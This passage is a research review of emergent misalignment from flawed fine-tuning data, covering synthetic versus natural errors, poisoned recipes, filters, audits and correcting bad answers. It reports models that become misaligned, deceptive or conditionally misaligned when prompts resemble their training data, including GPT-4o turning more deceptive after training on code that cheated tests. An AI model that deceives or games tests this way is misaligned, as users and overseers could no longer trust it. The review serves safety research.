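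The results are hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their scoring may explain part of the discrepancy. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

### Uniform and varied style

A synthetic dataset usually comes from one model with one set of instructions, so its answers resemble each other more than forum answers, which come from thousands of people. No study seems to have varied the number of writing styles while keeping the errors the same, but two have changed the form of the data in other ways.

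Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, converted bad medical advice and unpopular tastes into code, and insecure code into advice. For instance, a stated fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became the output of a Python function. These format changes reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

The paper attributes this to the distance between the training data and the test questions. On 822 prompts from real chats, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. However, the paper reports drops for all datasets, apparently including the insecure code rewritten as advice, which should have moved closer to the test questions. The rewriting may have weakened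 some of the data.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the subject of a prompt from its task by building 12 datasets, which covered advice, tutoring, critique and summarization in each of medicine, finance and sports. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject, so a model trained on bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a harmful summary of a medical text.

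A variety of subjects alone is therefore unlikely to make natural errors safe. A forum may cover hundreds of subjects, but most of its answers give advice, which is also what many users want from a chatbot.

### Errors that push in the same direction

Synthetic errors may also do more damage because they all teach a similar lesson. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated how much each example in the bad advice sets from Wang and colleagues contributed to misalignment. One of their methods uses the score

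s = (g · m) / (|g| |m|)

where g is the direction in which one example changes the model's parameters, and m is the direction that makes misaligned answers more probable. A score near 1 means that the example pushes the model towards misalignment, and a score near 0 means that it pushes somewhere unrelated.

Paulo and colleagues then retrained the open model OLMo 3 7B on different selections of bad career advice. These are the approximate results:

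| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about the same |
| Without the most influential 20% | 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Five percent of the data, about 295 examples, was enough to match the full set. The misalignment rate could reach 60 percent or stay at 20 percent, depending on which 5 percent was used. The number of wrong answers therefore doesn't reliably predict their effect, even when all of them are bad advice from the same source.

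Honest mistakes about unrelated matters may push a model in many directions, so that their effects partly cancel out. That would fit the weak effect of human data on GPT-4o, but no one seems to have calculated these scores for human mistakes. The effects of a mistake that many people copy, such as the insecure snippet in 32 Java answers, would not cancel out.

An experiment by Askin and colleagues offers indirect support. They trained a small model on artificial tasks and then taught it the wrong response to one task at a time. Misalignment spread further when the model had already learned that task well. Scattered mistakes follow no consistent rule, so they may be harder to learn and generalize from. But the artificial tasks had no real meaning, so the result may not transfer to advice about statins or taxes.

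### Could answer length explain the results?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, argue that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier studies suggest. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. After the first round of risky advice, the model gave many misaligned answers. About 40 safe examples were enough to make such answers much rarer, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect.

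The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, which made the recovery look faster and more lasting than it was. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

This weakens the case that a little good data reliably repairs a model. GPT-4o's recovery after 120 examples of secure code needs the same check, although it involved a different model and different data. Askin and colleagues found that good data from almost any of their 12 datasets restored alignment. That is broader evidence for reversal, but it does not show how much of the effect depends on length.

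Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment themselves, so their critique does not show that it is an artefact. They also tested only one model, mainly on financial advice. Domingues and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the content of the answers matters. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 bad datasets, 12 of which had a counterpart with the same prompts and good answers. The good answers caused almost no misalignment. Paulo and colleagues found that an example's length was a poor predictor of its influence.

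The effect varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, while Vetter and colleagues produced it in all four of theirs with bad medical, legal and security advice. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that developers can often avoid it by stopping training early. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that none of 29 learning schedules tested on one model and dataset improved alignment without making the model worse at its training task.

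Length would be a problem in an experiment with real forum data too. If the good answers are longer than the bad ones, removing the bad ones also changes the style of the dataset, so a change in the model's behaviour could come from the quality of the answers or from their style.

### Machine-written text in the sources

The distinction between natural and synthetic errors has become less clear since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web and a major source of training text. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on 24 percent of all pages in August 2026, and on 32.8 percent of pages only in English. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

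Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives much lower numbers, although it covers English pages from the same archive and uses one of the same detectors.

| Type of site | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes, including missed machine-written pages, while Pew reports the share of pages its detector flagged. Pew's detector flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages in early 2021, so it raised few false alarms, but a detector with few false alarms usually misses more AI text. The true share is therefore probably closer to the higher estimate. Both studies find much less AI text on government sites than on commercial ones, so official tax guidance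 is likely to contain less of it than commercial health websites.

Newer pages are more likely to show signs of AI authorship. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* reports that Pew found such signs in 10 percent of pages overall in July 2026, but in 35 percent of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch. A developer who collects only recent pages to avoid outdated advice will collect a larger share of machine-written text.

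Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers five days after the model's release. Its moderators said the answers read well but were often wrong, and came in faster than volunteers could check them. Some were still posted after the ban, and according to *SOGPTSpotter* (2026), moderators later used a detection tool to find and remove suspected ChatGPT answers.

Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, looked for signs of AI writing in 3.8 million answers on 170 other sites in the network. By spring 2023, words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", appeared about 14 percent more often than their earlier trend predicted. On the third of sites where users edited answers least, these words rose 29 percent compared with similar ordinary words, but on the most edited third they did not rise. These percentages don't measure the share of answers written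 by AI. Only 5.6 percent of answers had previously contained any of the words, and some people may have picked them up from reading AI text.

Estimates for other sources are less complete. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier studies which estimated that roughly 40 percent of articles on Medium and Quora, and more than 5 percent of new English Wikipedia articles, were AI-generated. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 open-access medical articles (2.7 percent), and only six of those disclosed using AI. Detection may not work well enough on code to give a useful figure. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) warns that its high detection rates in early years may reflect false alarms, repetitive code and later edits.

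A wrong answer that someone copied from a chatbot is natural in that nobody asked for the error, but synthetic in that a model wrote the text. The rewriting test by Wang and colleagues suggests that a model can be trained on such text without becoming incoherent, so the mistakes in it might have more effect than the same mistakes written by a person. No one seems to have tested this with AI answers scraped from real sites.

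## Can errors be found and repaired before training?

Filters can remove some errors before training, but no filter with published measurements comes close to removing all natural errors. Votes and acceptance barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Model graders and expert reviewers do better but still miss many errors. Correcting a bad answer seems to help more than deleting it, though the main evidence for this comes from synthetic errors.

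### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a share e of the items in a source is wrong, and a filter removes a share r of the wrong items and a share p of the right ones. The error rate among the remaining items is

e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − p)]

For example, suppose 30 percent of items are wrong, and a filter removes 60 percent of the wrong items and 10 percent of the right ones. Out of every 100 items, 12 wrong and 63 right ones remain, so the error rate falls only by about half, to 16 percent.

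Filtering multiplies the ratio of wrong to right items by (1 − r)/(1 − p), so a filter that removes equal shares of both makes the dataset smaller but no more accurate. A second filter with the same r and p would lower the 16 percent to about 8 percent, but only if it caught errors independently of the first. Errors that get past one filter are probably harder for the next one to catch too.

### Votes and reputation

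Keeping only accepted answers would have removed 63 percent of the insecure Java answers in the sample from *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, but also 62 percent of the secure ones. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), a study of 54,637 questions about the Ethereum blockchain, therefore treats acceptance as a sign of approval, not of correctness or security.

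Adding a minimum score may not help much, because votes partly follow acceptance. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a finding that after an asker accepted an answer, users voted for it over alternatives that previously had similar or higher scores.

Filtering by reputation works better. Keeping only the Java answers by users with at least 20,000 points would lower the insecure share from 45 to 34 percent, but it would also discard about six in seven answers. For health websites, nobody seems to have measured how much filtering by publisher reputation would lower the share of errors or how much text it would discard. The mixed results for government sites suggest that such a filter's accuracy would depend on the subject and the country.

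### Automatic checks

A compiler rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules, but it accepts valid code that uses a weak cipher. It would also reject many harmless forum snippets because they are fragments. Security scanners look for known weaknesses, but the Semgrep experiment described earlier gives no estimate of r.

Running the code is a stronger test. A common way to check a database query is to run it and a reference query on an example database and compare the results. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, tested this method with a program that searches for databases on which two queries would give different results. The program found such a database for 32.8 percent of the model-written queries that had passed. One of these queries averaged the prices of individual items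 instead of order totals, but it passed because the customer in the example database had never ordered more than one item at a time.

The 32.8 percent error rate was measured after filtering. Some of the differences may appear only with unusual data, so a smaller share of queries could fail in practice.

### Model graders

Zhu and colleagues also measured how well a language model finds natural errors in training data. They drew about 2,500 examples at random from BIRD, a public training set of questions about databases paired with SQL queries. Experts corrected 52.1 percent of the queries, and 61.1 percent of the examples had an error in the query, the question or the background information. Before the experts reviewed the examples, a tool built on OpenAI's o3 had checked them. Its error reports were correct 90.6 percent of the time, but it found only 24.5 percent of the errors.

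In *Know Your Context Bank*, Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to filter 6,980 BIRD examples, and removed about 19 percent. The experts had checked 1,821 of the same questions and corrected the query in 45.6 percent of them. The filter removed 343 of those 1,821, including 317 that the experts had corrected. It therefore removed 38 percent of the wrong queries and 3 percent of the right ones, lowering the error rate from 46 to 35 percent.

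A GPT-5 grader did better on medical text. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) divided chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections into short sections. The grader flagged 71 percent of the sections that the study's medical experts judged wrong, and 90 percent of its flags were correct. These figures are somewhat inflated because the grader's flags had helped determine which sections the experts examined. In new runs without this advantage, it typically flagged 67 percent of the wrong sections, and 82 percent of its flags were correct.

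A grader's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to check. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models had only to decide whether a clinical summary contained a given fact, and it agreed with the majority of seven physicians better than a single physician did (κ = 0.81 against 0.67). In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a model graded open answers against a reference answer, and its agreement with medical experts was lower (κ = 0.649). The model relied on overlap with the reference and often missed errors of context. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five model graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Forum answers come without a reference answer, so grading them is probably harder.

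Synthetic errors are much easier to find than natural ones. Paulo and colleagues ran WildGuard, a safety classifier, on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. Given one good answer and one bad one, it would rate the bad one more harmful 99.98 percent of the time. A developer who tested a filter only on synthetic errors would greatly overestimate how many natural errors it catches.

### Expert review

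Experts also miss errors. In the study by Cecil and Freedman, the first reviewers were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. On average they found 21 percent of the sections later judged wrong. The medical professionals found only 12 percent, and the AI researchers 37 percent. The professionals may have found fewer because they could rely on what they already knew, while the others had to consult at least one source per answer.

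The final judgments are uncertain too. When two medical experts judged the same disputed section, they disagreed 19 percent of the time. They also saw comments from the earlier reviewers and GPT-5, which may have led them to confirm some errors that were not real. Reviewing whole answers is even less reliable. Most of the longer answers that received the top rating for accuracy contained at least one section later judged wrong.

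A second expert can catch some of the first one's mistakes. In the BIRD project, 16.2 percent of the first corrections failed a second expert's check, and some examples needed four rounds.

The table applies the measured filters to a source in which 30 percent of items are wrong. Instead of p, most studies report precision, q, which is the share of flagged items that are wrong. In those cases, p = er(1 − q) / [q(1 − e)], where e is the error rate in that study.

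| Filter and material | Wrong items removed | Right items removed | Error rate left, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers only, Java security | 63% | 62% | 30% |
| First reviewers, medical sections | 21% | 2% | 26% |
| o3 reviewer, database examples | 25% | 4% | 25% |
| High-reputation users only, Java security | 89% | 83% | 21% |
| Two model graders, database queries | 38% | 3% | 21% |
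| GPT-5 in new runs, medical sections | 67% | 10% | 14% |

These are rough estimates, because a filter's accuracy on one kind of error may not carry over to another.

### How many items must an audit check?

A developer can estimate the remaining error rate by checking a random sample of the filtered data. If the true rate is q, the chance of finding no error in n items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

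n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

An audit that finds no errors in 59 random items shows with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299 items. If the audit allows one error, showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes 93 items.

These numbers assume that the checker catches every error. A checker who catches only 21 percent of errors, like the average first reviewer of the medical answers, would need 284 items without a reported error to establish the 5 percent limit. If that checker reported no errors in 59 items, the true rate could still be as high as 24 percent.

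A small sample can also miss a cluster of errors. If one subject makes up 1 percent of the data and every answer on it is wrong, a sample of 59 answers has a 55 percent chance of missing them all. Developers should therefore sample high-risk subjects separately.

### Does cleaning improve the model?

Li, Pourreza and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the 5,648 BIRD examples that passed their filter, and fine-tuned another copy on a random set of the same size. The model trained on filtered data answered 2.6 percentage points more test questions correctly, averaged over four passes through the data. A third copy, trained on a set that kept all the rejected examples and dropped good ones instead, did worst in three of the four passes.

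Each copy was trained only once, and results normally vary by about 1.3 points between runs. The test may also understate the benefit, because it used BIRD's original answers, many of which are wrong too. Still, this is rare evidence on natural errors, and it suggests that a filter can help even if it misses most of them.

Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect with reinforcement learning. Training Kimi-K2.6 on their corrected examples raised its accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points on two corrected tests. Training it on the original BIRD set, which was 3.8 times as large, lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points. These results may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning.

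Checking items one at a time cannot find every problem, because items that are each defensible can still conflict. Two queries that count customers may both be defensible, even if one counts each customer once and the other counts every record. Li, Pourreza and colleagues put example queries in the prompt of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model answered 75.2 percent of questions correctly when the examples followed the same convention as the test, but 58.1 percent when half followed the opposite one. Without examples, it scored 57.3 percent. This experiment tested prompting rather than training. Legal answers from different states could conflict in a similar way.

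### Correcting bad answers or deleting them

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared the two methods on the same bad answers. The training set had 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chat examples. Epifano chose 10, 25 or 50 percent of the bad answers at random, then either deleted them or had another model write correct answers to the same questions. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B on each version of the data and asked each trained model 56 unrelated questions, 20 times each. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned, averaged over three training runs. With the unaltered data, it was 28.5 percent.

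| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The differences were statistically significant at 25 and 50 percent but not at 10 percent. With a quarter of the bad answers treated, correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on Gemma 4 12B and by 14.9 points on Qwen models trained on bad financial advice.

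Correcting a quarter of the bad answers led to less misalignment than deleting half of them, even though correction left 38 percent of the training set wrong and deletion left 33 percent. The overall corruption level therefore does not explain the result. A more likely reason is that correction gave the model good medical answers to learn from, while deletion left almost all of the remaining medical advice bad, because the other examples were general chat.

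Further tests support this explanation. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them had no clear benefit. Deleting a quarter and adding correct answers to new medical questions had part of the effect of correcting them. Adding accepted human answers from Stack Exchange sites about subjects such as bicycles and pets made little difference, with the rate at 26.3 percent, but adding versions of those answers rewritten by a model lowered it to 21.8 percent.

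Correction also improved the answers to new medical questions, though scores on standard medical exams hardly changed in any condition.

Repair after training also worked. Epifano briefly trained the misaligned models on 1,712 corrected answers, and misalignment fell from 28.5 to 2.4 percent. Training on correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5 percent, and training on general chat reduced it to 14.9 percent. Epifano did not test whether prompts resembling the bad data would bring the misalignment back, as they did after dilution.

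These experiments started with known, synthetic errors. On a real forum, the developer would first have to find the errors, and the model that writes the corrections could add new ones. Even in these experiments, 7.9 percent of the corrections in the 25 percent condition failed a strict check.

### Which bad examples do the most harm?

If a few bad examples cause most of the harm, a developer could correct those first. As described earlier, Paulo and colleagues found large differences between pieces of bad career advice. They also divided the data into tenths by estimated influence and trained a model on each. Training on the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower.

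The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these traits explained only part of their effect. Removing the fifth of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly reduce misalignment. Influence scores from different models agreed only moderately on car advice, and some were negatively correlated on career and education advice, so a developer would probably need to recalculate them for each model.

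Epifano had less success with influence scores. A method that seemed accurate on the groups of examples used to develop it (a rank correlation of 0.87) failed on 20 new groups (−0.05). The new groups were random and contained similar amounts of bad advice, which made them hard to rank. But the influence scores also did worse in training than a simpler method, in which a language model picked the 685 most harmful-looking examples. Of these, 684 were bad advice, and correcting them lowered misalignment to 22.3 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for correcting the 685 that the influence scores ranked highest. The language model's ratings cost a few dollars, whereas the influence scores took almost 12 hours to compute on a high-end processor.

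## How do the measured error rates compare with the levels that do damage?

Many of the measured error rates are higher than the lowest corruption levels that changed a model's behaviour, but most of these comparisons are misleading because the two numbers are shares of different things. When converted to the same basis, insecure answers make up well under 1 percent of a typical broad training set, below every level that did damage in the insecure-code experiments. A training set built from one forum or one risky subject can reach some of those levels.

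The table lists each source's measured error rate and, for each experiment, the lowest corruption level with a visible effect. Plain misalignment means misaligned answers to ordinary questions that don't resemble the training data.

| Type | Source or experiment | Figure | Share of what | Error counted, or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Java security answers, Fischer and colleagues | 45% | Security answers | Insecure code |
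| Source | Java answers, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues | 31% | Posts | Possible misuse of a library |
| Source | Public Python code, Improta and colleagues | 5% | Functions | Any problem flagged by Semgrep |
| Source | COVID-19 websites, Stern and colleagues | Under 10% to 58% | Websites | At least one inaccurate statement |
| Source | Weight-loss websites, Fappa and Micheli | 54% and 94% | Websites | Unsubstantiated claims |
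| Source | Four patient forums | 6% to 24% | Replies or comments | Refuted, inappropriate or misleading advice |
| Source | IRS emails in 2005, TIGTA | 30% | Replies | Wrong or incomplete answer |
| Source | IRS walk-in offices, TIGTA | 46% | Assisted visits | Wrong answer to one of three questions |
| Source | IRS phone lines, TIGTA | 7% | Calls | Inaccurate information |
| Experiment | Obvious errors in finance, health and law, Ouyang and colleagues | 50% | Training examples | More bad answers in the field |
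| Experiment | Subtle errors in the same fields, Ouyang and colleagues | 75% | Training examples | More bad answers in the field |
| Experiment | Flawed Python functions, Improta and colleagues | 5% | Training examples | More flagged code than after cleaning |
| Experiment | Subtly wrong health advice, Wang and colleagues | 25% | Training examples | Plain misalignment |
| Experiment | Insecure code mixed with secure code, Wang and colleagues | 75% | Training examples | Plain misalignment |
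| Experiment | Insecure code mixed with chat, Dubiński and colleagues | 5% | Training examples | Conditional misalignment |
| Experiment | Poisoned fish recipes, Dubiński and colleagues | 10% | Training examples | Conditional misalignment |
| Experiment | Bad medical advice mixed with everyday instructions, Hu and colleagues | 1% | Training examples | Less honesty under pressure |
| Experiment | Vulnerable code written by people, Wang and colleagues | No clear effect at 100% | Training examples | Plain misalignment |

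The 45 percent figure for Stack Overflow is a share of its security answers only, so it can't be compared directly with the 5 percent of the whole training set at which insecure code caused conditional misalignment.

The errors also differ greatly in severity from row to row. A COVID-19 website counts as inaccurate if it contains even one inaccurate statement, but the wrong answers in the experiments were often wrong throughout. After Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on data with 90 percent subtle errors, it answered a question about freelance income in five sentences, each misstating a different tax rule.

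The effects might begin at lower levels than the researchers tested. The smallest share of bad medical advice that Hu and colleagues tested was 1 percent, and the smallest share of poisoned recipes tested was 10 percent.

The error rate that does damage in one field may also be a poor guide to the rate that does damage in another. Li, Dai and colleagues compared the directions in which different bad datasets shifted a model's activations. Datasets written as advice or chat shifted them in similar directions. But in a Qwen model, the shift from bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the shift from unpopular tastes rewritten as code (a cosine similarity of −0.12, where 1 means the same direction).

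### From websites to claims and answers

Suppose every page makes n claims, and each claim has the same chance c of being wrong, whatever the other claims on the page are like. The share of pages with at least one error is then s = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, and solving for c gives

c = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n)

Four of the COVID-19 studies found inaccurate statements on 28 to 58 percent of websites. If each site counts as one page with 20 claims (both assumptions), the lower figure gives 1 − 0.72^(1/20), or about 1.6 percent of claims. The result depends heavily on the assumed number of claims:

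| Pages with an error | 5 claims per page (assumed) | 20 claims (assumed) | 50 claims (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 58% | 15.9% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The formula probably gives too low a rate, because it treats errors as independent. With 20 claims per page, it implies that a page with any error has only 1.2 wrong claims on average, but real errors cluster on bad sites. In one weight-loss study that Fappa and Micheli reviewed, every site with unsubstantiated claims made them about nutrition, and 47 percent of those sites also made them about physical activity.

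The adenoid websites provide a rough check. Jiang and colleagues found that more than half of the information was inaccurate on 14.8 percent of the English sites, and they cite similar shares for websites about varicose veins (17 percent) and melanoma (14 percent). If the adenoid sites are equally long, more than 7 percent of their information would be wrong even if all the other sites were perfect. If we assume that half the claims on each faulty COVID-19 site were wrong, the share of wrong claims would be 14 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

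Fine-tuning experiments measure the share of answers that are wrong, so the claim rate must also be converted to a rate per answer. Suppose a developer turns the pages into answers with five claims each. If 1.6 percent of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 8 percent of the answers contain an error. If half the claims on each faulty page are wrong, nearly every answer from those pages contains an error, which amounts to about 27 percent of all answers.

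A site rate of 28 percent can therefore correspond to 8 to 27 percent of answers, even with the number of claims fixed. At the low end, most faulty answers would have one wrong claim and four right ones, which is much milder than the training data in the experiments.

### From a subset to the whole training set

Measurements of insecure code need a different conversion, because they cover only a small part of a source. The share of the training set that consists of insecure answers is

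insecure share of security answers × security share of the source × source's share of the training set

If 2 percent of a question-and-answer source concerns security, and that source makes up 40 percent of the training set, then at the measured error rate of 45 percent, faulty security content makes up 0.45 × 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.36 percent, of the training set.

Two measurements suggest that 2 percent is generous. Croft and colleagues classed a little over 1 percent of the Stack Overflow threads they searched as security discussions. Fischer, Wang and colleagues filtered more than 40 million posts and selected 23,224 as probably related to Java security, less than 0.06 percent. That figure is too low for security as a whole, because it covers only Java and the 40 million posts include questions.

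The table shows how the result changes. The percentages in the column headings are assumed.

| Security share of the source | Source is 10% of the set | Source is 40% | Source is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (Java only) | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1% (close to the measured share of threads) | 0.05% | 0.18% | 0.45% |
| 2% (assumed) | 0.09% | 0.36% | 0.9% |
| 10% (assumed) | 0.45% | 1.8% | 4.5% |

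None of these combinations reaches the 5 percent at which insecure code caused conditional misalignment. When the source makes up 40 percent of the training set, security answers would have to be 28 percent of the source to reach that level.

The calculation leaves out every other kind of fault. If all programming answers misused libraries as often as the Java ones seem to (31 percent), and the source again made up 40 percent of the set, about 12 percent of the set would be answers that misuse a library. Many of these misuses are only missing error handling, which is a much milder fault than accepting any certificate.

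Adding unrelated data also doesn't change the error rate on security questions. Insecure answers may be 0.36 percent of the whole set, but they are 45 percent of the security answers and 70 percent of those on SSL/TLS. A model that learns how to check a certificate from this source still learns from those answers. The poisoned fish recipes had the same structure. The overall rate is probably the better guide to how a model answers unrelated questions, and the rate within a subject to how it answers questions on that subject.

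### Training on one source alone

If a developer fine-tunes only on one forum, the corruption level is that forum's error rate per answer. For the message board for people with implanted defibrillators, this would be 24 percent, or 33 percent if the developer dropped the advice that was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

The result still depends on how severe the errors are and how the data is later processed. If only half of the inappropriate advice were as bad as the wrong answers in the experiments (an assumed share), the comparable level would be 12 percent. Mixing the forum data with an equal amount of correct advice would lower that to 6 percent. A filter that worked as well as GPT-5 did on medical text would instead reduce the original 24 percent to about 10 percent.

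### The four fields compared

The next table compares plausible corruption levels in real sources with the levels that did damage in experiments. "Within" means at or above the lowest level that had the effect. No real source can lie above the range, because experimenters still found harm when almost all the training data was wrong. For health and tax, the range in the conditional misalignment column comes from insecure code and poisoned recipes, because no one has measured the lowest harmful level for health or tax data.

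| Training data | Plausible corruption level | In-field harm | Plain misalignment | Conditional misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Python functions | 5% flawed, 1% insecure | Within | Below | Below |
| Broad set with 40% programming Q&A (assumed) | 0.36% insecure | Below | Below | Below |
| Java security answers only | 45% | Within | Below | Within |
| Answers made from health pages | 8–27% | Below | Mostly below | Within |
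| One patient forum | 6–24%, or 12–52% without unclear replies | Mostly below | Depends on the forum | Within |
| One legal forum | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Written tax answers | At most 30% | Below | Below | Within |

The comparison is most reliable for code, because part of it needs no conversion. Improta and colleagues trained models on the same public Python functions in which they had measured the flaws, and found in-field harm at that natural error rate. About 1 percent of the functions had a security issue, which is below the 5 percent level for conditional misalignment. The error rate in a training set of only security answers would be well above 5 percent, but still below the 75 percent at which insecure code caused plain misalignment.

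Error rates on patient forums are mostly below 50 percent, the level at which obvious errors harmed GPT-4o's performance in the field it was trained on. The exception is the Danish Facebook group, where 52 percent of the clearly right or wrong comments were misleading. Forum mistakes are often closer to the subtle kind, which did no visible harm to performance in the field until they made up 75 percent of the data. However, subtly wrong health advice caused clear misalignment at 25 percent, and the forums come much closer to that level. Training pairs that physicians have checked, like those in *SafeMed-R1*, have error rates far below all of these levels. No one has published an error rate for the doctors' replies used to train ChatDoctor.

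The planted medical falsehoods are not in the table because their 0.001 percent share was of a general pretraining corpus. Natural errors probably make up a much larger share. If health pages were 1 percent of such a corpus (an assumed figure) and 1.6 percent of their claims were wrong, false health claims would make up 0.016 percent of the corpus, 16 times the planted share. But the comparison model presumably also learned from web text containing ordinary mistakes, so the study measured the effect of adding falsehoods to those mistakes.

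For law, the error rate of the forums is unknown. If 30 percent of a forum's answers were wrong (an assumed figure), the rate would be below the levels at which either obvious or subtle errors did in-field harm to GPT-4o. But if the training pairs also omitted the state, and half of the correct answers applied only in some states (also an assumption), 65 percent of the answers would be wrong for at least some users. Forums are a small part of a broad corpus like the Pile of Law, where the more important unknown is how much of the case law is no longer valid.

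No experiment trained a model on tax answers alone. The closest is the finance experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, whose test questions covered topics such as quarterly tax payments and the difference between a hobby and a business. In that experiment, harm within finance began at an error rate of 50 percent for obvious errors, and harmful answers to unrelated questions began at 75 percent. The error rate for IRS emails is at most 30 percent, which is below both levels.

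The 46 percent error rate in the TIGTA walk-in audit is almost as high as the level that causes in-field harm, but most of the wrong answers were about the refund question. A training set with the same pattern would be almost entirely wrong on the refund rule and much more accurate on the others. The error rate in official tax publications is probably well below 30 percent, though no one has measured it.

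### The case for alarm

A developer who uses only ordinary tests could miss most of the damage in these experiments. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on data with 5 percent insecure code seemed safe until a prompt resembled the training data. Users of a specialized model will send such prompts all the time, because its training data comes from the field they ask about.

Other results suggest that a clean test score is weak evidence of safety. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on automatic tests, for example by changing or skipping them. The model had a clean score of zero on the 44 prompts that had revealed the effects of bad advice. But it became more deceptive in other tests, including one of whether it confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have. The "toxic persona" feature was also more active in this model,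 as it was in models trained on data that was only 5 percent bad.

Specialized models may also face the kind of question that brings out misalignment. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent but harmful answer. An open-ended question about a risky financial decision leaves more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. After training on bad data, models gave more misaligned answers to prompts with more room. Patients, taxpayers and people with legal problems often ask such open-ended questions.

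The lowest damaging levels come from tests of honesty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* reports harm from 1 percent bad medical data, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) concludes that 1 to 5 percent of misaligned examples is enough to cause substantial dishonesty. Almost every source in the first table would exceed 1 percent if a developer used it alone.

The evidence from mixtures is seriously limited, however, because Dubiński and colleagues added harmless data only to datasets that make a model emergently misaligned when used alone. Their 5 percent figure therefore applies to real forum errors only if training on those errors alone would also cause emergent misalignment, which no one has shown.

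The evidence that low percentages of bad data make models less honest is also less solid than it appears. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama only on severely wrong medical answers, its deception rate was 34 percent, compared with 22 percent after training on correct ones. If entirely bad data adds only 12 points, a test with 180 scenarios is unlikely to detect the effect of 2 percent bad data. The framework report used the same three kinds of bad data (mathematics, code and medicine), so it may not be independent confirmation.

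The evidence on natural errors comes from the Python experiment, and it supports a narrower concern. Training on ordinary flaws at their ordinary rate made a model reproduce more of them, but there was no sign that it made the model malicious.

### The case for calm

Real human mistakes have not caused emergent misalignment in any published test, which is the best reason for calm. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on vulnerable code and bad mathematics answers, the models that remained coherent were almost never misaligned. Both datasets consisted entirely of bad examples, a higher error rate than that of any source in the first table.

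Misalignment stayed low when Vetter and colleagues trained models on human-written stories about villains, as it did with random human-written web documents. A dark subject alone is therefore not enough to make a text dangerous to train on.

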